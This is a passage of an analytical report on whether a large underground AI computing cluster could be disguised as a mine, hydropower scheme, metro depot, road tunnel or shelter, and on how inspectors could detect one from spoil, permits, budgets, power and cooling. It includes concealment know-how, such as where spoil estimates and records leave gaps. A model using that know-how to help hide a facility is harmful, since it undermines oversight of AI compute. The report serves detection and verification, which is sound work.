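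The halls are also the wrong shape for computers. They are long, narrow and very tall, since a turbine and its generator stand one above the other under a crane. At the widths assumed above, the two halls at Snowy 2.0 would have about 12,000 square meters of floor. The 150 MW example needs 30,000, as much as both of Baihetan's powerhouses combined. Builders could put several stories of racks in a tall hall, as Lefdal's operators do on a smaller scale, but the turbines already occupy the halls that the scheme can justify.

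Engineers still have some freedom. They add adits so that crews can dig a long tunnel from several points at once, and some of these have no later use. Baihetan has more than 400 tunnels and shafts, and few outsiders could say what each is for. Designs also change. The state government approved changes to Snowy 2.0's exploratory works twice within about four months, including a shorter tunnel and a different way of digging it. An unexplained branch on one drawing would be a reason to ask for the next version of the drawing.

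### How closely outsiders could count the rock

In principle, outsiders could compare the amount of spoil with the project's design, but the result would be rough. At Snowy 2.0, the contractor FGJV expects 9.9 million cubic meters of spoil, measured after placement and compaction. About 6.0 million comes from the side with the power station, 3.4 million from the upper reservoir and 0.5 million from the area around the surge shaft. FGJV plans to reuse about 2 million, partly to make flat floors in the round tunnels, so measuring only the dumps would underestimate the total.

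The headline dimensions give a much lower estimate. If all 29.7 kilometers of waterway had the same diameter as the boring machines, they would produce 3.1 million cubic meters of solid rock, and the two halls would add 0.6 million. With the same 25 percent allowance for broken rock, the total is 4.7 million, less than half of the builders' figure. The other 5.2 million comes from ordinary work such as access tunnels, water intakes and new roads. But this is more than the spoil from the 1 GW example, so someone who knew only the headline dimensions could not rule the cluster out.

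Even the builders' own figures are slightly inconsistent. In their table, the surge shaft area produces 0.5 million cubic meters, of which 0.2 million will be reused. That leaves 0.3 million for a dump outside the national park, which matches the table's bottom row, but the row for the area itself lists 0.7 million. This is almost certainly a mistake, in a document that the state's planning department had reviewed, but the difference of 0.4 million is nearly as large as the entire volume in the 150 MW example.

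The size of the excavated rock gives some evidence of how it was dug. Blasting leaves coarse pieces, more than 100 millimeters across on average at Snowy 2.0, while boring machines leave finer material. If the plans show only a bored tunnel, a lot of coarse rock beside the portal might mean that crews had excavated a hall, or that the boring machine had broken down and they had started blasting.

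### The physics laboratory at Jinping

Builders have openly added large halls to a hydropower scheme before. In Sichuan, the Yalong River makes a bend of about 150 kilometers around Jinping Mountain. The Jinping II power station sends water straight through the mountain in four headrace tunnels, each almost 17 kilometers long. The developer, the same company that built Ertan, first drove two road tunnels through the mountain and finished them in 2008.

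The road tunnels interested physicists because they pass under as much as 2,400 meters of rock, which provides the shielding from cosmic rays that dark matter experiments need. Few underground sites are better shielded or as easy to reach by truck. In 2009, Tsinghua University agreed with the developer to build a laboratory off one of the tunnels. The China Jinping Underground Laboratory opened in December 2010 with about 4,000 cubic meters of space.

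Work on a much larger second phase began in 2014, and the enlarged laboratory opened in December 2023 with a volume of about 330,000 cubic meters. That is almost three-quarters of the volume in the 150 MW example, and it had nothing to do with generating electricity. But it is only about 4 percent of the volume of the four headrace tunnels, so if nobody had announced the laboratory, measuring the spoil from the whole scheme would probably not have revealed it.

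Its shape is less like a data center's. The eight experimental halls are each about 65 meters long, 14 meters wide and 14 meters high, and together they make up less than a third of the total volume. Much of the rest is connecting tunnels. The halls have about 7,300 square meters of floor, enough for roughly 36 MW of computers at the density used in the worked example.

The physicists wanted partners and recognition, so they published the laboratory's layout and their results, and foreign scientists could visit. The depth of the rock also explains the location of the halls. If a state claimed that extra halls at another power station were a laboratory, outsiders could ask what the experiments were and who had seen them.

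### How the two worked examples compare

The table compares both clusters with the excavations described above. The Snowy 2.0 percentages include the 25 percent allowance because that project's total is for compacted spoil.

| Excavation | Million m³ | 150 MW example | 1 GW example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bingham Canyon, one year at the rate above | 57 | 1% | 5% |
| Baihetan, all underground works | 25 | 2% | 12% |
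| Snowy 2.0, all spoil | 9.9 | 6% | 38% |
| Kiruna, ore raised in 2018 | 5.8 | 8% | 51% |
| LG-2, powerhouse | 2.8 | 16% | 107% |
| Lefdal, chambers | 1.9 | 23% | 156% |
| Ertan, three main halls | 0.9 | 50% | 335% |

The smaller cluster would be a minor addition to any of the large projects, but the bigger one would be a major part of Snowy 2.0 and more than the entire LG-2 powerhouse.

Only a few schemes are so large that the 1 GW example would be small by comparison. The largest is on the Yarlung Tsangpo in Tibet, where China began building five power stations in July 2025, with a reported total capacity of about 60,000 MW. If the builders removed as much rock per megawatt as at Baihetan, they would dig out about 94 million cubic meters. The 1 GW example would equal about 3 percent of that, and the 150 MW example about half a percent. The true figure could be quite different because the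 river falls about 2,000 meters over a short distance. A greater drop needs less water per megawatt, so the tunnels can be narrower, though they may also have to be longer.

### How much each could account for, and for how long

A large room-and-pillar mine could account for the halls of the 150 MW example, and the very largest could account for those of the 1 GW example. The rooms would be about the right shape, and the miners would have a commercial reason to cut them. A pit or a caving mine could account for the excavated rock but not the halls. The explanation lasts as long as the mine sells its product, which can be decades. Miners worked the limestone at Boyers for about half a century.

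A hydropower scheme can account for less extra space than its total volume suggests. At one of the largest, an extra half a million cubic meters could go unnoticed because the amount of spoil is uncertain, and builders added nearly that much at Jinping. An extra three million would be hard to explain at any scheme in the table, including Baihetan, where it would exceed the volume of both powerhouses. The halls would also need a purpose unrelated to water, so the explanation would be weak as soon as anyone saw the layout.

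A hydropower scheme would also explain the digging for less time than a mine would. The planners of Snowy 2.0 allowed five years for the main digging and expected the station to operate by late 2026. A boring machine then got stuck for about a year, and in August 2023 the company moved completion to December 2028 and raised the cost to A$12 billion, according to WattClarity's *A tale of two mega-projects*. Such delays are common in genuine schemes, so a few extra years of digging would not be suspicious.

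Most of the activity should stop once construction ends. The NSW Department of Planning, Industry and Environment expected up to 2,000 workers at the peak of construction and between 8 and 16 once the station is running. The area in use at the surface should shrink from as much as 630 hectares to 92. A cluster would still need technicians and spare parts every day. To keep up with new chips, which Teague and colleagues say arrive every 12 to 18 months, it would also need whole racks. A power station with a staff of 16 would not explain that traffic, but a working mine could, because trucks come and go there all year.

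## Metros, road tunnels and civil-defense shelters as explanations

Unlike most mines and hydropower schemes, a metro runs under a city, so thousands of people have a reason to care where its builders dig. The largest metro programs move about as much earth as the Baihetan hydropower scheme. Most of the space they create is in long, narrow tubes, but their stations and depots have much broader halls. Road tunnels have few such halls. Civil-defense shelters differ from both because people expect them to be large, empty and hard to enter.

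### What metro builders dig

Most of a metro's length is in running tunnels, the tubes that trains travel through. Builders bore either two tubes with one track each or one larger tube for both tracks. London's Elizabeth line, called Crossrail during construction, has two tubes. *Crossrail project* (King, Thomas and Stenning, 2017) gives a diameter of 7.1 meters for the excavation and 6.2 meters inside the concrete lining. Each kilometer of route therefore produced about 79,000 cubic meters of earth (2 × π × 3.55² × 1,000). In Paris, one tube usually holds both tracks. Implenia, a Swiss contractor, bored a 9.15-meter tube for an extension of line 11, which produced about 66,000 cubic meters per kilometer.

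Stations require much more digging per meter than the tunnels between them. In soft ground, crews often build a station box, sinking concrete walls from the surface and digging out the earth between them. The four boxes on the line 11 extension are about 100 meters long, 20 meters wide and 30 to 41 meters deep, or 60,000 to 82,000 cubic meters each. In hard rock, crews blast the station as a cavern. They also need a wider cavern wherever a crossover lets trains switch from one track to the other. The depots where trains park overnight are mostly on the surface.

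In Region Stockholm's *A patchwork of tunnels* (2022), a project manager for the city's new metro lines explains that the public areas are only a fraction of what the builders dig. Service tunnels run beside almost all the new rail tunnels, and cross tunnels connect the two. Stations also need technical rooms, ventilation shafts, and other shafts that relieve the air pressure in front of moving trains.

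The volume of the running tunnels is therefore a poor guide to the total spoil. The Société des grands projets, the public company building the new Paris lines, expects 7.5 million tonnes of spoil from the eastern part of line 15, which has 23 kilometers of tunnel. At 2 tonnes per cubic meter, that is about 163,000 cubic meters per kilometer, twice what the tube alone would produce. Skanska's *Subway extension, Nacka* describes a short section in Stockholm where 1.2 kilometers of tunnel, a platform and two deep shafts required the removal of 300,000 cubic meters of rock, or 250,000 cubic meters per kilometer.

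Published totals can also mislead. The Construction Index's *Crossrail tunnelling is now complete* (2015) attributes six million tonnes of excavated earth to the project's eight boring machines. But 42 kilometers of tunnel at that diameter comes to 1.66 million cubic meters, or about 3.3 million tonnes. The rest probably came from the 14 kilometers of concourses, caverns and shafts that the Institution of Civil Engineers lists separately. They would account for the difference if they averaged 11 meters across, a reasonable width for a station tunnel. The whole project then comes to about three million cubic meters, the same as the 1 GW example.

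### Why a depot suits computers better than a tube

A running tunnel with an internal diameter of 6.2 meters has room for a flat floor about 5 meters wide. The 150 MW example needs 30,000 square meters of floor, or 6 kilometers of tunnel. With a cable reach of about 50 meters in each direction, a switch could serve racks along 100 meters of tunnel. That stretch has 500 square meters of floor, enough for 2.5 MW at the density used in the example, so the cluster would be a string of about 60 such groups.

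Longer fibers could join the groups, so a cluster in a tube would still be possible. But the network is already complicated in a compact hall. Teague and colleagues cite a reference design for 8,192 chips in which 256 switches near the racks each connect to 36 central ones. In a tube, those connections would have to run for kilometers beside the cooling pipes. Each meter of tunnel would release 25 kW of heat, and a technician replacing a rack would probably block the only aisle.

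Station boxes are wide enough, but each has a footprint of only about 2,000 square meters. By volume, the 150 MW example equals six to eight of the boxes on line 11, and the 1 GW example equals roughly 37 to 50, compared with 68 stations in the whole new Paris network. A city might build one or two station shells years before it needs them, but nobody would expect it to build six that early.

A depot is a much closer match. Sweden Underground's *Norsborg Metro Depot* describes a train depot near Stockholm that Skanska began blasting out of hard rock in December 2012. Its three caverns are each 450 meters long and 24 meters wide, with a combined floor area of 32,400 square meters, slightly more than the 150 MW example needs. Crews removed 320,000 cubic meters of rock in two years, about 70 percent of the example's volume. Even at the lower density planned for the Lefdal mine, the caverns would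 have enough floor space for about 108 MW.

Stockholm's transport authority had ordinary reasons to put the Norsborg depot underground. It could not find a suitable site on the surface, the caverns are cheap to heat and have few entrances for vandals, and builders wanted the excavated rock. Implenia is digging another underground train shed, about 450 meters long, beside a track tunnel in the south of the city. Later additions are also normal in hard rock. Sweden Underground's *Benefits for building facilities underground* notes that owners can enlarge many sites by blasting a new cavern next to the old one, as Stockholm has done several times at a wastewater plant.

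The Norsborg depot has space for 17 trains and employs about a hundred people, so it is fairly easy to check whether the caverns serve their stated purpose. The 1 GW example would need the floor area of six such depots. The Paris builders plan only seven depots for 200 kilometers of line, so six extra underground depots would be hard to justify anywhere.

### How much earth a whole network produces

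An extra cavern might add little to the spoil from a project as large as the Grand Paris Express, the new metro lines in Paris. Gaudron (2024), in *Grand Paris Express Gestion des déblais Economie circulaire*, expects the project to produce 49 million tonnes of spoil, or about 24.5 million cubic meters. The 150 MW example would add 2 percent to that, and the 1 GW example 12 percent.

The forecast itself has changed by more than 2 percent. Gaudron's earlier presentation, *Décarboner la construction*, gave 47 million tonnes. The increase of 2 million tonnes since then is roughly a million cubic meters, more than twice the volume of the 150 MW example. Revised station designs and wetter ground than builders expected can explain it without a secret project.

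As at Snowy 2.0, reuse makes the spoil hard to measure afterward. The builders used 1.15 million tonnes from line 16, about the weight of all the rock from the 150 MW example, to fill old quarry tunnels and shape a park northeast of Paris. Their records are a better guide, because the builders aim to trace every load with a single digital system. But outsiders would need access to those records and a reason to trust them.

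### Road tunnels and the example of Rogfast

A road tunnel is wider than a metro tunnel, with a flat roadway and space for fans and signs. Long tunnels also need escape routes, ventilation shafts, pumping stations and widened areas where trucks can turn.

Rogfast, under construction beneath a fjord in western Norway, will be the world's longest undersea road tunnel. The tender notice on Mercell, a procurement website, lists two main tubes 26.7 kilometers long, each with a 10.5-meter profile, and a 3.5-kilometer branch to the island of Kvitsøy. A full circle 10.5 meters wide has an area of 87 square meters. The real profile is somewhat smaller because the floor is flat, so digging both tubes removes at most about 173,000 cubic meters of rock per kilometer.

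The table compares this with the metro tubes and with Lærdal, a single-tube Norwegian road tunnel 24.5 kilometers long. Road Traffic Technology reports that 2.5 million cubic meters of rock were removed at Lærdal, including the rock from 15 turning areas and the wide caverns that divide the tunnel into four sections.

| Tunnel | Volume per km of route | Length equal to 150 MW example | Length equal to 1 GW example |
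|---|---|---|---|
| Paris line 11, one tube | 66,000 m³ | 6.8 km | 46 km |
| Elizabeth line, two tubes | 79,000 m³ | 5.7 km | 38 km |
| Lærdal, all rock | 102,000 m³ | 4.4 km | 29 km |
| Rogfast, two main tubes | 173,000 m³ | 2.6 km | 17 km |

The total for Rogfast is less certain. Road Traffic Technology reports up to 8.5 million cubic meters of rock, but the main tubes and the branch account for only about 4.9 million. If the larger figure means solid rock, the remaining 3.6 million came from other parts of the project. If it means freshly blasted rock, which can take up 60 percent more room than it did in the ground, the solid volume would be about 5.3 million, leaving only 0.4 million. The two readings differ by about as much rock as the whole 1 GW example, so a checker would first have to find out how the builders measured it.

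Most of the extra spaces at Rogfast are small. *Deep ventilation works mark progress on world record subsea road tunnel* describes the section around Kvitsøy, which has 8.8 kilometers of twin tunnel, 38 cross-passages, 154 emergency stations and 17 technical buildings. Its two ventilation shafts are each about 230 meters deep and 9 meters wide. Together they hold about 29,000 cubic meters, or 6 percent of the volume in the 150 MW example.

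Only the junction under Kvitsøy could explain broad halls. The B1M's *Inside the World's Deepest Subsea Tunnel* describes slip roads, two roundabouts and several access tunnels there, about 250 meters underground, and says crews have worked on eight tunnel faces at once. An outsider might not notice another hall on a drawing of that junction. But few road tunnels have a junction like this, and drivers will pass through this one every day after the planned opening in 2033.

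Side tunnels are ordinary too. Before starting on the main tubes, the Rogfast builders dug a 2-kilometer side tunnel to remove rock, and they will later use it for ventilation. CETU's *État des lieux 2026 des tunnels de transport en France* (2026), a survey by the French government's tunnel center, says the 57.5-kilometer rail tunnel between France and Italy on the Lyon–Turin line needs 163 kilometers of galleries. The two running tubes account for 115 kilometers of that, and the other 48 are for access, ventilation and safety. A long, unexplained side tunnel is therefore weak evidence of a hidden purpose, although a wide hall at the end of it would be stronger evidence.

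A tunnel project can explain the excavated rock more easily than the power demand. Rogfast will have 245 fans along the road. If each draws 50 kW, they will need about 12 MW when all are running, less than a tenth of the smaller cluster's load. Metros use more, but the entire London Underground averages only about 140 MW, so a single new line could not explain the smaller cluster's 150 MW. RICS, a professional body for surveyors, puts Stockholm's electrical capacity at 3.5 GW, rising to 6.5 GW when a new cable tunnel opens in 2028. The smaller cluster would use 4 percent of the present capacity and the larger one 29 percent.

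### Who would notice an extra cavern

City projects have many witnesses. Crossrail employed more than 10,000 people at 40 sites, according to New Atlas. King and colleagues report that engineers assessed how the ground might move under 17,500 third-party pipes, buildings and other structures, and installed instruments along the route to check their predictions. In soft ground, a large extra cavern would probably make nearby buildings settle in ways not predicted in the published plans.

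Tunnelling through hard rock moves the ground less, but people feel the blasts. Itinera's *Stockholm Metro expansion project* (2026) reports about 21,500 blasts between April 2019 and March 2026. The builders keep the city's residents informed about the work, so if blasting continued under a street where no tunnel was planned, someone would presumably complain.

Outside organizations also see the plans. The European Investment Bank has lent about €1.15 billion for Stockholm's metro extension, and its public file on the project, *Stockholm Metro Extension* (2018), covers 19.6 kilometers of line and 11 underground stations. Norway's road authority published Rogfast's lengths and cross-sections when it invited bids, and it hired the geotechnical institute NGI to check the quality of the work independently, as NGI describes in *Ensuring quality in the world's deepest road tunnel* (2026). Sweden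 and Norway are open societies, however, and a government that paid for its own metro and kept the contracts secret would have no foreign lender to satisfy, though it would still have to satisfy residents.

However, most of these witnesses know only that someone is digging. The Stockholm project had more than 40 sections in progress at its peak, and the Paris builders ran as many as 22 boring machines at once. With so many sites and so much spoil, someone would find a 2 percent discrepancy only by comparing the full records with the full design.

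Precise measurements of excavated earth can still miss the rock dug from a hidden cavern. Crossrail's contractors fitted most of their boring machines with two separate scales, each accurate to within 0.5 percent, to make sure they were not removing too much earth. An error of 0.5 percent in 1.66 million cubic meters is only about 8,000 cubic meters. But the scales weighed only what the machines cut, and crews normally dig a large cavern by other means, so an auditor would need the records from every shaft.

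The witnesses are therefore better at revealing a cavern that appears on no plan than one with a false label. City engineers also have to know what is already underground, because an unmarked hall would endanger the next project. Some of Crossrail's tunnels passed within half a meter of working metro lines. A well-known but unremarkable hall, such as a depot or a large technical room, is a harder case for an inspector. Thousands of people could confirm that it exists without knowing what is inside.

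### Why a shelter rules out so little

A civil-defense shelter has to protect people from bombs, so it should have thick rock above it, heavy doors, filtered air and its own generators. Its halls should be empty in peacetime, and its owner may refuse to discuss the layout or admit visitors. An underground cluster might have all these features except the empty halls, and an outsider can't see whether the halls are empty.

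Features that real shelters and disguised clusters share hardly change the odds that a site hides a cluster. If, to use made-up numbers, 95 percent of real shelters and 99 percent of disguised clusters had backup generators, finding generators would multiply those odds by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. A shelter, unlike a mine, can also go unused for fifty years and still be consistent with its stated purpose.

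The Sonnenberg tunnel in Lucerne, Switzerland, is a well-documented example of a road tunnel openly built to double as a civil-defense shelter. Its two motorway tubes, each about 1.5 kilometers long, could shelter 20,000 people. Tunnels and Tunnelling describes a seven-story cavern between the tubes, with a command post, an operating theater and a radio studio. The doors are 1.5 meters thick and weigh 350 tonnes, according to Swissinfo. NPR's *Switzerland is a neutral nation but has more nuclear bunkers* describes an entrance through a children's playground. A visitor who didn't know the tunnel's public history might find these features suspicious.

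The shelter was also much less useful than its designers intended. Structurae reports that officials later cut its estimated capacity to between 10,000 and 17,000 people and that the shelter could not be made ready within hours. In 2006 the authorities decided to stop using the road tubes as a shelter but keep room for 2,000 people in the cavern. Real shelters can be oversized and impractical, so these flaws are not a sign of deception.

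Size is a better test. SwissCommunity's *Sonnenberg bunker is drawing attention due to the war in Ukraine* puts the space per person at one square meter. At that ratio, the halls of the 150 MW example would shelter 30,000 people and those of the 1 GW example 200,000. Sonnenberg was meant for about a third of Lucerne's residents, who lived close enough to reach it. A shelter for 200,000 people beside a small mountain town would hold far more people than live nearby. This test does not work for a military command bunker, because its staff and equipment are secret.

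Sonnenberg's two uses were also meant for different times. Cars used the tubes in peacetime, and people would have sheltered there in a war, but a computing cluster needs its space all the time. The same conflict arises in Finland, where owners can use a shelter for other purposes but must be able to clear it within 72 hours. They can remove play equipment in that time, but they could hardly remove a hall full of computers, pipes and cables.

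Helsinki is the best example of how large shelters normally are. The Independent's *Inside the vast underground bunkers ready to protect Helsinki from Putin* reports about 5,500 shelters in the city, with space for close to 950,000 people. The average shelter therefore holds about 170 people, and most are far too small for a cluster. thisisFINLAND's *Helsinki underground* reports about ten million cubic meters of underground space of every kind, spread across nearly 500 sites. The average site is therefore about 20,000 cubic meters, and the 150 MW example would be as big as 22 average sites.

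Helsinki's total underground volume has also grown slowly. The City of Helsinki (2009) counted about nine million cubic meters in roughly 400 facilities and tunnels, and reserved another 100 sites in a published plan. Both totals are rounded, but they suggest growth of about a million cubic meters since then. The 150 MW example would equal almost half of that growth, and the 1 GW example would be three times as large as the growth. A shelter of either size would be exceptional even in a city known for building underground.

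Some shelters already contain data centers. *Sea-Cooled Data Center Heats Homes in Helsinki* (Data Center Knowledge, 2011) describes one in a wartime bomb shelter 30 meters below the Uspenski Cathedral. It had a capacity of about 2 MW, used seawater for cooling and sent its waste heat to the city's heating network. In Stockholm, the internet provider Bahnhof runs a data center called Pionen in a civil-defense bunker from 1943, and Miller reports that the company is converting another bunker in Gothenburg. On Finland's west coast, Glesys operates 8,500 square meters of data center space in a former ammunition tunnel (Glesys, 2026), enough for about 42 MW at the density in the worked example.

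All these companies reused old halls, and they advertise their sites. The builders of new bunkers who spoke to Jones in early 2025 reported interest from several companies but no finished projects. A few megawatts of computers in a shelter is therefore normal, but there is no well-known case of a city digging a new shelter and filling it with 150 MW of them.

### Civil defense in Chinese and Iranian metros

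Some governments expect metros to double as shelters. China's Civil Air Defense Law, in force since 1997, requires cities to take air defense into account when they build underground transport lines. It also requires new civilian buildings to include basements that can serve as shelters, under rules set by the state, and it lets investors use and profit from civil-defense works in peacetime. Planners had already designed Beijing's first metro line, which opened in 1969, partly for war.

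In China, blast doors and reinforced rooms in a metro station therefore show only that the builders followed the rules. A business in a shelter is not suspicious either. But the law doesn't explain a hall much larger than the station needs, or a power supply that the trains and the shelter could not use. An inspector would have to compare a station with others in the same city, because almost every Chinese station would look unusual next to one in London or Paris.

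In Iran, a much smaller project drew suspicion as soon as officials announced it. In November 2024, Deccan Herald carried a report from the Iranian news agency Tasnim about a tunnel linking a Tehran metro station to the Imam Khomeini hospital. The city council's head of transport called it the country's first tunnel "with defensive applications". Israel had struck military sites near Tehran the month before.

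The Jerusalem Post's *Iran builds 'defensive tunnel' in Tehran to avoid future Israeli attacks* (2024) suggested that the tunnel could be cover for moving nuclear, military and government operations underground. It said that Iran had buried secret sites before, and that Israel's strikes that year had not hit any civilian locations, so a hospital did not seem to need a tunnel.

The first is a fair reason to watch Iran closely, but it applies to every tunnel in the country. The second was weak even then, because governments build shelters against future attacks. It became weaker in June 2025, when Israeli strikes hit residential buildings in Tehran. The newspaper offered no evidence about the tunnel itself, such as its length, extra halls or an unusual power line.

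The size of the tunnel also limits what it could hide. If it is 500 meters long with a cross-section of 40 square meters, which is generous for a passage between a station and a hospital, its volume is 20,000 cubic meters, about 4 percent of the volume of the 150 MW example. It might hold a command post or serve as a route for moving officials out of sight, but it would be too small for a large cluster.

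### A verdict on each type

A metro could explain the 150 MW example if the halls passed for a depot, since the real depot at Norsborg has the right floor area. The explanation could last for decades, but only while trains used the depot. No ordinary metro could explain the 1 GW example, whose halls would need as much floor area as six depots. In either case, the running tunnels could explain a large amount of excavated earth, but not the halls.

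Road tunnels are the weakest explanation of the five. A long tunnel produces enough rock for either cluster, and its side tunnels are hard for outsiders to judge. But it needs almost no broad halls, little power and few staff once it opens.

Civil defense would be the hardest explanation for outsiders to disprove by looking at the entrance, doors or guards, but it is much less convincing as an explanation for the facility's size. Both examples would be huge by Helsinki's standards, and the larger one would need a city's population nearby to be plausible. A shelter also explains only occasional use of its generators. Those at Sonnenberg could supply electricity for two weeks.

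The table ranks metros, road tunnels and civil-defense shelters alongside mines and hydropower schemes. A rank of 1 means the explanation fits a large cluster best or, in the last column, that the fewest people would be able to question it. The ranks are rough judgments based on typical large projects.

| Type | Volume | Shape of halls | Available power | Fewest witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine | 1 | 2 (room-and-pillar only) | 2 | 2 |
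| Hydropower scheme | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Metro | 3 | 3 (depots) | 3 | 5 |
| Road tunnel | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Civil-defense shelter | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

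## Signs that a project serves another purpose

A mine is a plausible explanation for a large excavation, but it may be false. Investigators can test the explanation at every stage, from the first plans to daily operation. A sign counts against the stated purpose only if it is much more likely at a site that hides a cluster than at a genuine one.

### How much a sign is worth

The CIA article *Bayes Theorem for Analysis* calls evidence diagnostic when it is more likely under one hypothesis than another. The likelihood ratio measures that difference. If half of all hidden clusters would show a sign but only 5 percent of genuine projects would, the ratio is 10, and seeing the sign multiplies the odds of a hidden cluster by 10. In the article's method, analysts judged only the likelihood ratio of each new piece of evidence, and a computer updated the odds. This made it harder for an analyst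 who already suspected a site to count that suspicion again with every new report.

The same sign can be strong evidence at one site and weak evidence at another. Koopmanschap and Barten report that 43 percent of US commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. If every large data center had cooling towers, finding them would multiply the odds of a data center by about 33 (1/0.03) at a small building but only 2.3 (1/0.43) at a large one. Nobody seems to have published such figures for mines or metro depots, so a checker would have to estimate them from similar sites.

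*Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* sets out a procedure that Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. Analysts list all the explanations they can think of, discard evidence that does not help choose between them, and then try to disprove each explanation. For a mine whose purpose is in doubt, the list should include an ammunition store, a command post and a badly run mine as well as an AI cluster.

Most individual signs will be weak. Happer, Cornwall and colleagues reviewed sensing methods for DARPA, the US military's research agency, in *Characterization of Underground Facilities* (1999). They concluded that a finished underground site's function can be very hard to determine and that no single piece of information is unambiguous.

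The table lists 14 signs in roughly the order in which they would appear.

| Sign | Expected if the stated purpose is true | Expected if the site hides a cluster | How to observe it | Commonest innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor economic sense | Ore, falling water or passengers justify the cost | Cost exceeds any plausible return | Geological surveys, prices, forecasts | Prestige, subsidy or optimism |
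| Odd permits | Permits match the project's machines and waste | Permits for too much power or cooling, or missing permits | Public registers | Patchy records |
| Odd budget | Most money goes to digging and known machinery | Large unexplained spending after the digging | Budgets, tenders, company accounts | Cost overruns or corruption |
| Too much spoil | Spoil roughly matches the design | Half a million cubic meters or more of extra rock | Satellite measurements of dumps, truck records | Bad ground or a changed design |
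| Adits or caverns with no function | Every opening has a use | Broad halls close together, with their own access | Images of entrances, drawings, vibration sensors | Temporary access for crews |
| Digging after the stated work ends | Crews leave | Blasting or boring continues | Vibration sensors, fresh spoil | Repairs or an extension |
| Too much electrical capacity | Supply suits the trains, pumps or fans | 150 MW or more beyond that need | Images of power lines and transformers | Room for growth, or a shared line |
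| Large cooling plant | Little cooling, except in deep mines | Enough to remove nearly all the site's power as heat | Images of fans, water intakes and outfalls | Cool air for miners |
| Fiber links | Lines for control systems and telephones | Perhaps extra lines or a second route | Trenches, construction notices | Telecom firms using the same tunnel |
| Clean, dry, lined halls | Bare or sprayed rock in a mine, finished rooms elsewhere | Sealed walls, level floors, filtered air | Visits, workers' accounts | Workshops, control rooms or laboratories |
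| Missing ore, water, trains or traffic | Regular output or use | Little or none | Images, trade records, timetables | Low prices, drought or a late opening |
| Power flowing into a generating site | Exports, or a regular storage cycle | Steady inflow, or exports that are too low | Grid data, sensors near the line | Pumping, maintenance or a nearby factory |
| Steady heat | Heat varies with shifts, trains or seasons | Nearly constant heat, day and night | Thermal images, water temperature | Fans that never stop, or warm groundwater |
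| Lasting security | Guards suit the hazards, and the public can enter where it should | Tight security continues or grows after the opening | Images, visitors' accounts | Fear of sabotage, or a military secret |

### Plans, permits and money

A genuine project should make sense to whoever pays for it. A mine needs ore worth extracting and a way to get it to a buyer, and a hydropower scheme needs enough falling water to produce the planned output. But a poor business case is a weak sign, because governments often build things that lose money. A mine whose widest halls are far from the ore would be more suspicious, since miners have little reason to dig large halls there. Someone hiding a cluster would look for strong rock, thick cover and a good power supply.

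Permits can reveal equipment that the official story leaves out. Permits for a row of gas turbines at a road tunnel, for example, would be a reason to question the project's stated purpose. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists permits, satellite images and company statements as the most common and useful sources on a known data center. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI estimated the capacity of Prometheus, a Meta site in Ohio, from gas turbine permits, land use maps and pictures of cooling equipment.

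However, the permits may be in another jurisdiction. xAI's Colossus 2 data center is in Memphis, Tennessee, but the company put gas turbines for it across the state border in Mississippi, so a search of Tennessee's records alone could have missed them. Even in the United States, state and local laws differ and some construction records are not public, and a missing permit means very little in a country that publishes few of them.

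A project's budget could reveal a hidden data center because computers cost so much. Epoch AI estimates that Prometheus has cost $18 billion so far for 691 MW, or about $26 million per megawatt, according to 404 Media. At that rate, a 150 MW cluster would cost about $3.9 billion. That much unexplained spending would stand out in the accounts of most mines or metro lines, especially after the digging was over. But a state could pay for the computers from a different budget, so ordinary-looking project accounts do not rule out a hidden data center.

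### Spoil and unexplained halls

Extra spoil is useful evidence of a hidden cluster at a small project but almost worthless at a large one, where the same excess is smaller relative to the error in the estimate. Suppose a checker estimates the total volume of an excavation with a standard error of 20 percent, so that about two-thirds of estimates fall within 20 percent of the truth, and finds an excess equal to the volume of a hidden cluster. If the errors follow a bell curve, the likelihood ratio in favor of a hidden cluster is e^(d²/2), where d is the excess divided by the standard error.

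For a project with a declared volume of one million cubic meters, a 20 percent standard error is 200,000 cubic meters. The excess of 450,000 cubic meters in the 150 MW example then gives d = 2.25 and a ratio of about 13. For a project of five million cubic meters, the same excess gives d = 0.45 and a ratio of only 1.1, but the 1 GW example would still stand out, with d = 3 and a ratio of 90. The 20 percent error may be too low, since the headline dimensions of Snowy 2.0 accounted for less than half of its expected spoil.

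A checker can count a site's entrances in images of the surface and compare the number with the published design. Happer and colleagues rated imagery as promising for finding adits (horizontal entrance tunnels). An extra adit hardly changes the odds that a project serves another purpose, but a group of broad halls with no stated use would raise them a lot.

The underground halls are difficult to observe. Happer and colleagues considered using sensors that record ground vibrations from digging and machinery. Locating a source takes at least three sensors, and more give a better result. In solid rock, the sensors have to be within about 200 to 600 meters of the source to pick up the highest useful frequencies, which could resolve details of 20 to 50 meters. The power station at Snowy 2.0 is about 800 meters underground, too deep for surface sensors to resolve details that small. Lower frequencies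 travel farther, but at 10 hertz the waves in rock are about 500 meters long, which is too coarse to separate one hall from the next. Sensors have improved since that 1999 study, but rock still absorbs high frequencies.

Continued digging is easier to detect than the shape of a hall because a tunnel boring machine uses megawatts of power and pushes directly against the rock. Happer and colleagues cite measurements of several microns of ground movement 50 meters above a working machine. A nearby sensor could detect boring that continued for a year after the stated tunnels were complete, although the crews might be making repairs or digging an extension.

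### Power, cooling and the finished halls

Once digging ends, the checker can compare the site's equipment with what its stated purpose would require. The Federation of American Scientists describes how to identify this equipment in satellite images with a resolution of 50 centimeters or better. A substation has large transformers, which change the voltage, while a switchyard only routes power and usually has none. Backup generators look like rows of thin rectangles without fans. Cooling towers stand in clusters and have large round fan openings.

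A large electrical supply is a strong sign at a road tunnel such as Rogfast, which needs little power, but 150 MW would be normal at a large mine or hydropower station. The substation may be out of sight. The Federation warns that substations in hot, dry countries are often indoors, and at Lefdal the transformers are inside the mountain. A power line to the site may still be visible, but its size shows only how much power it could carry. Happer and colleagues thought that sensors about 100 meters from a line could measure its current and voltage, and therefore how much power the machinery was drawing.

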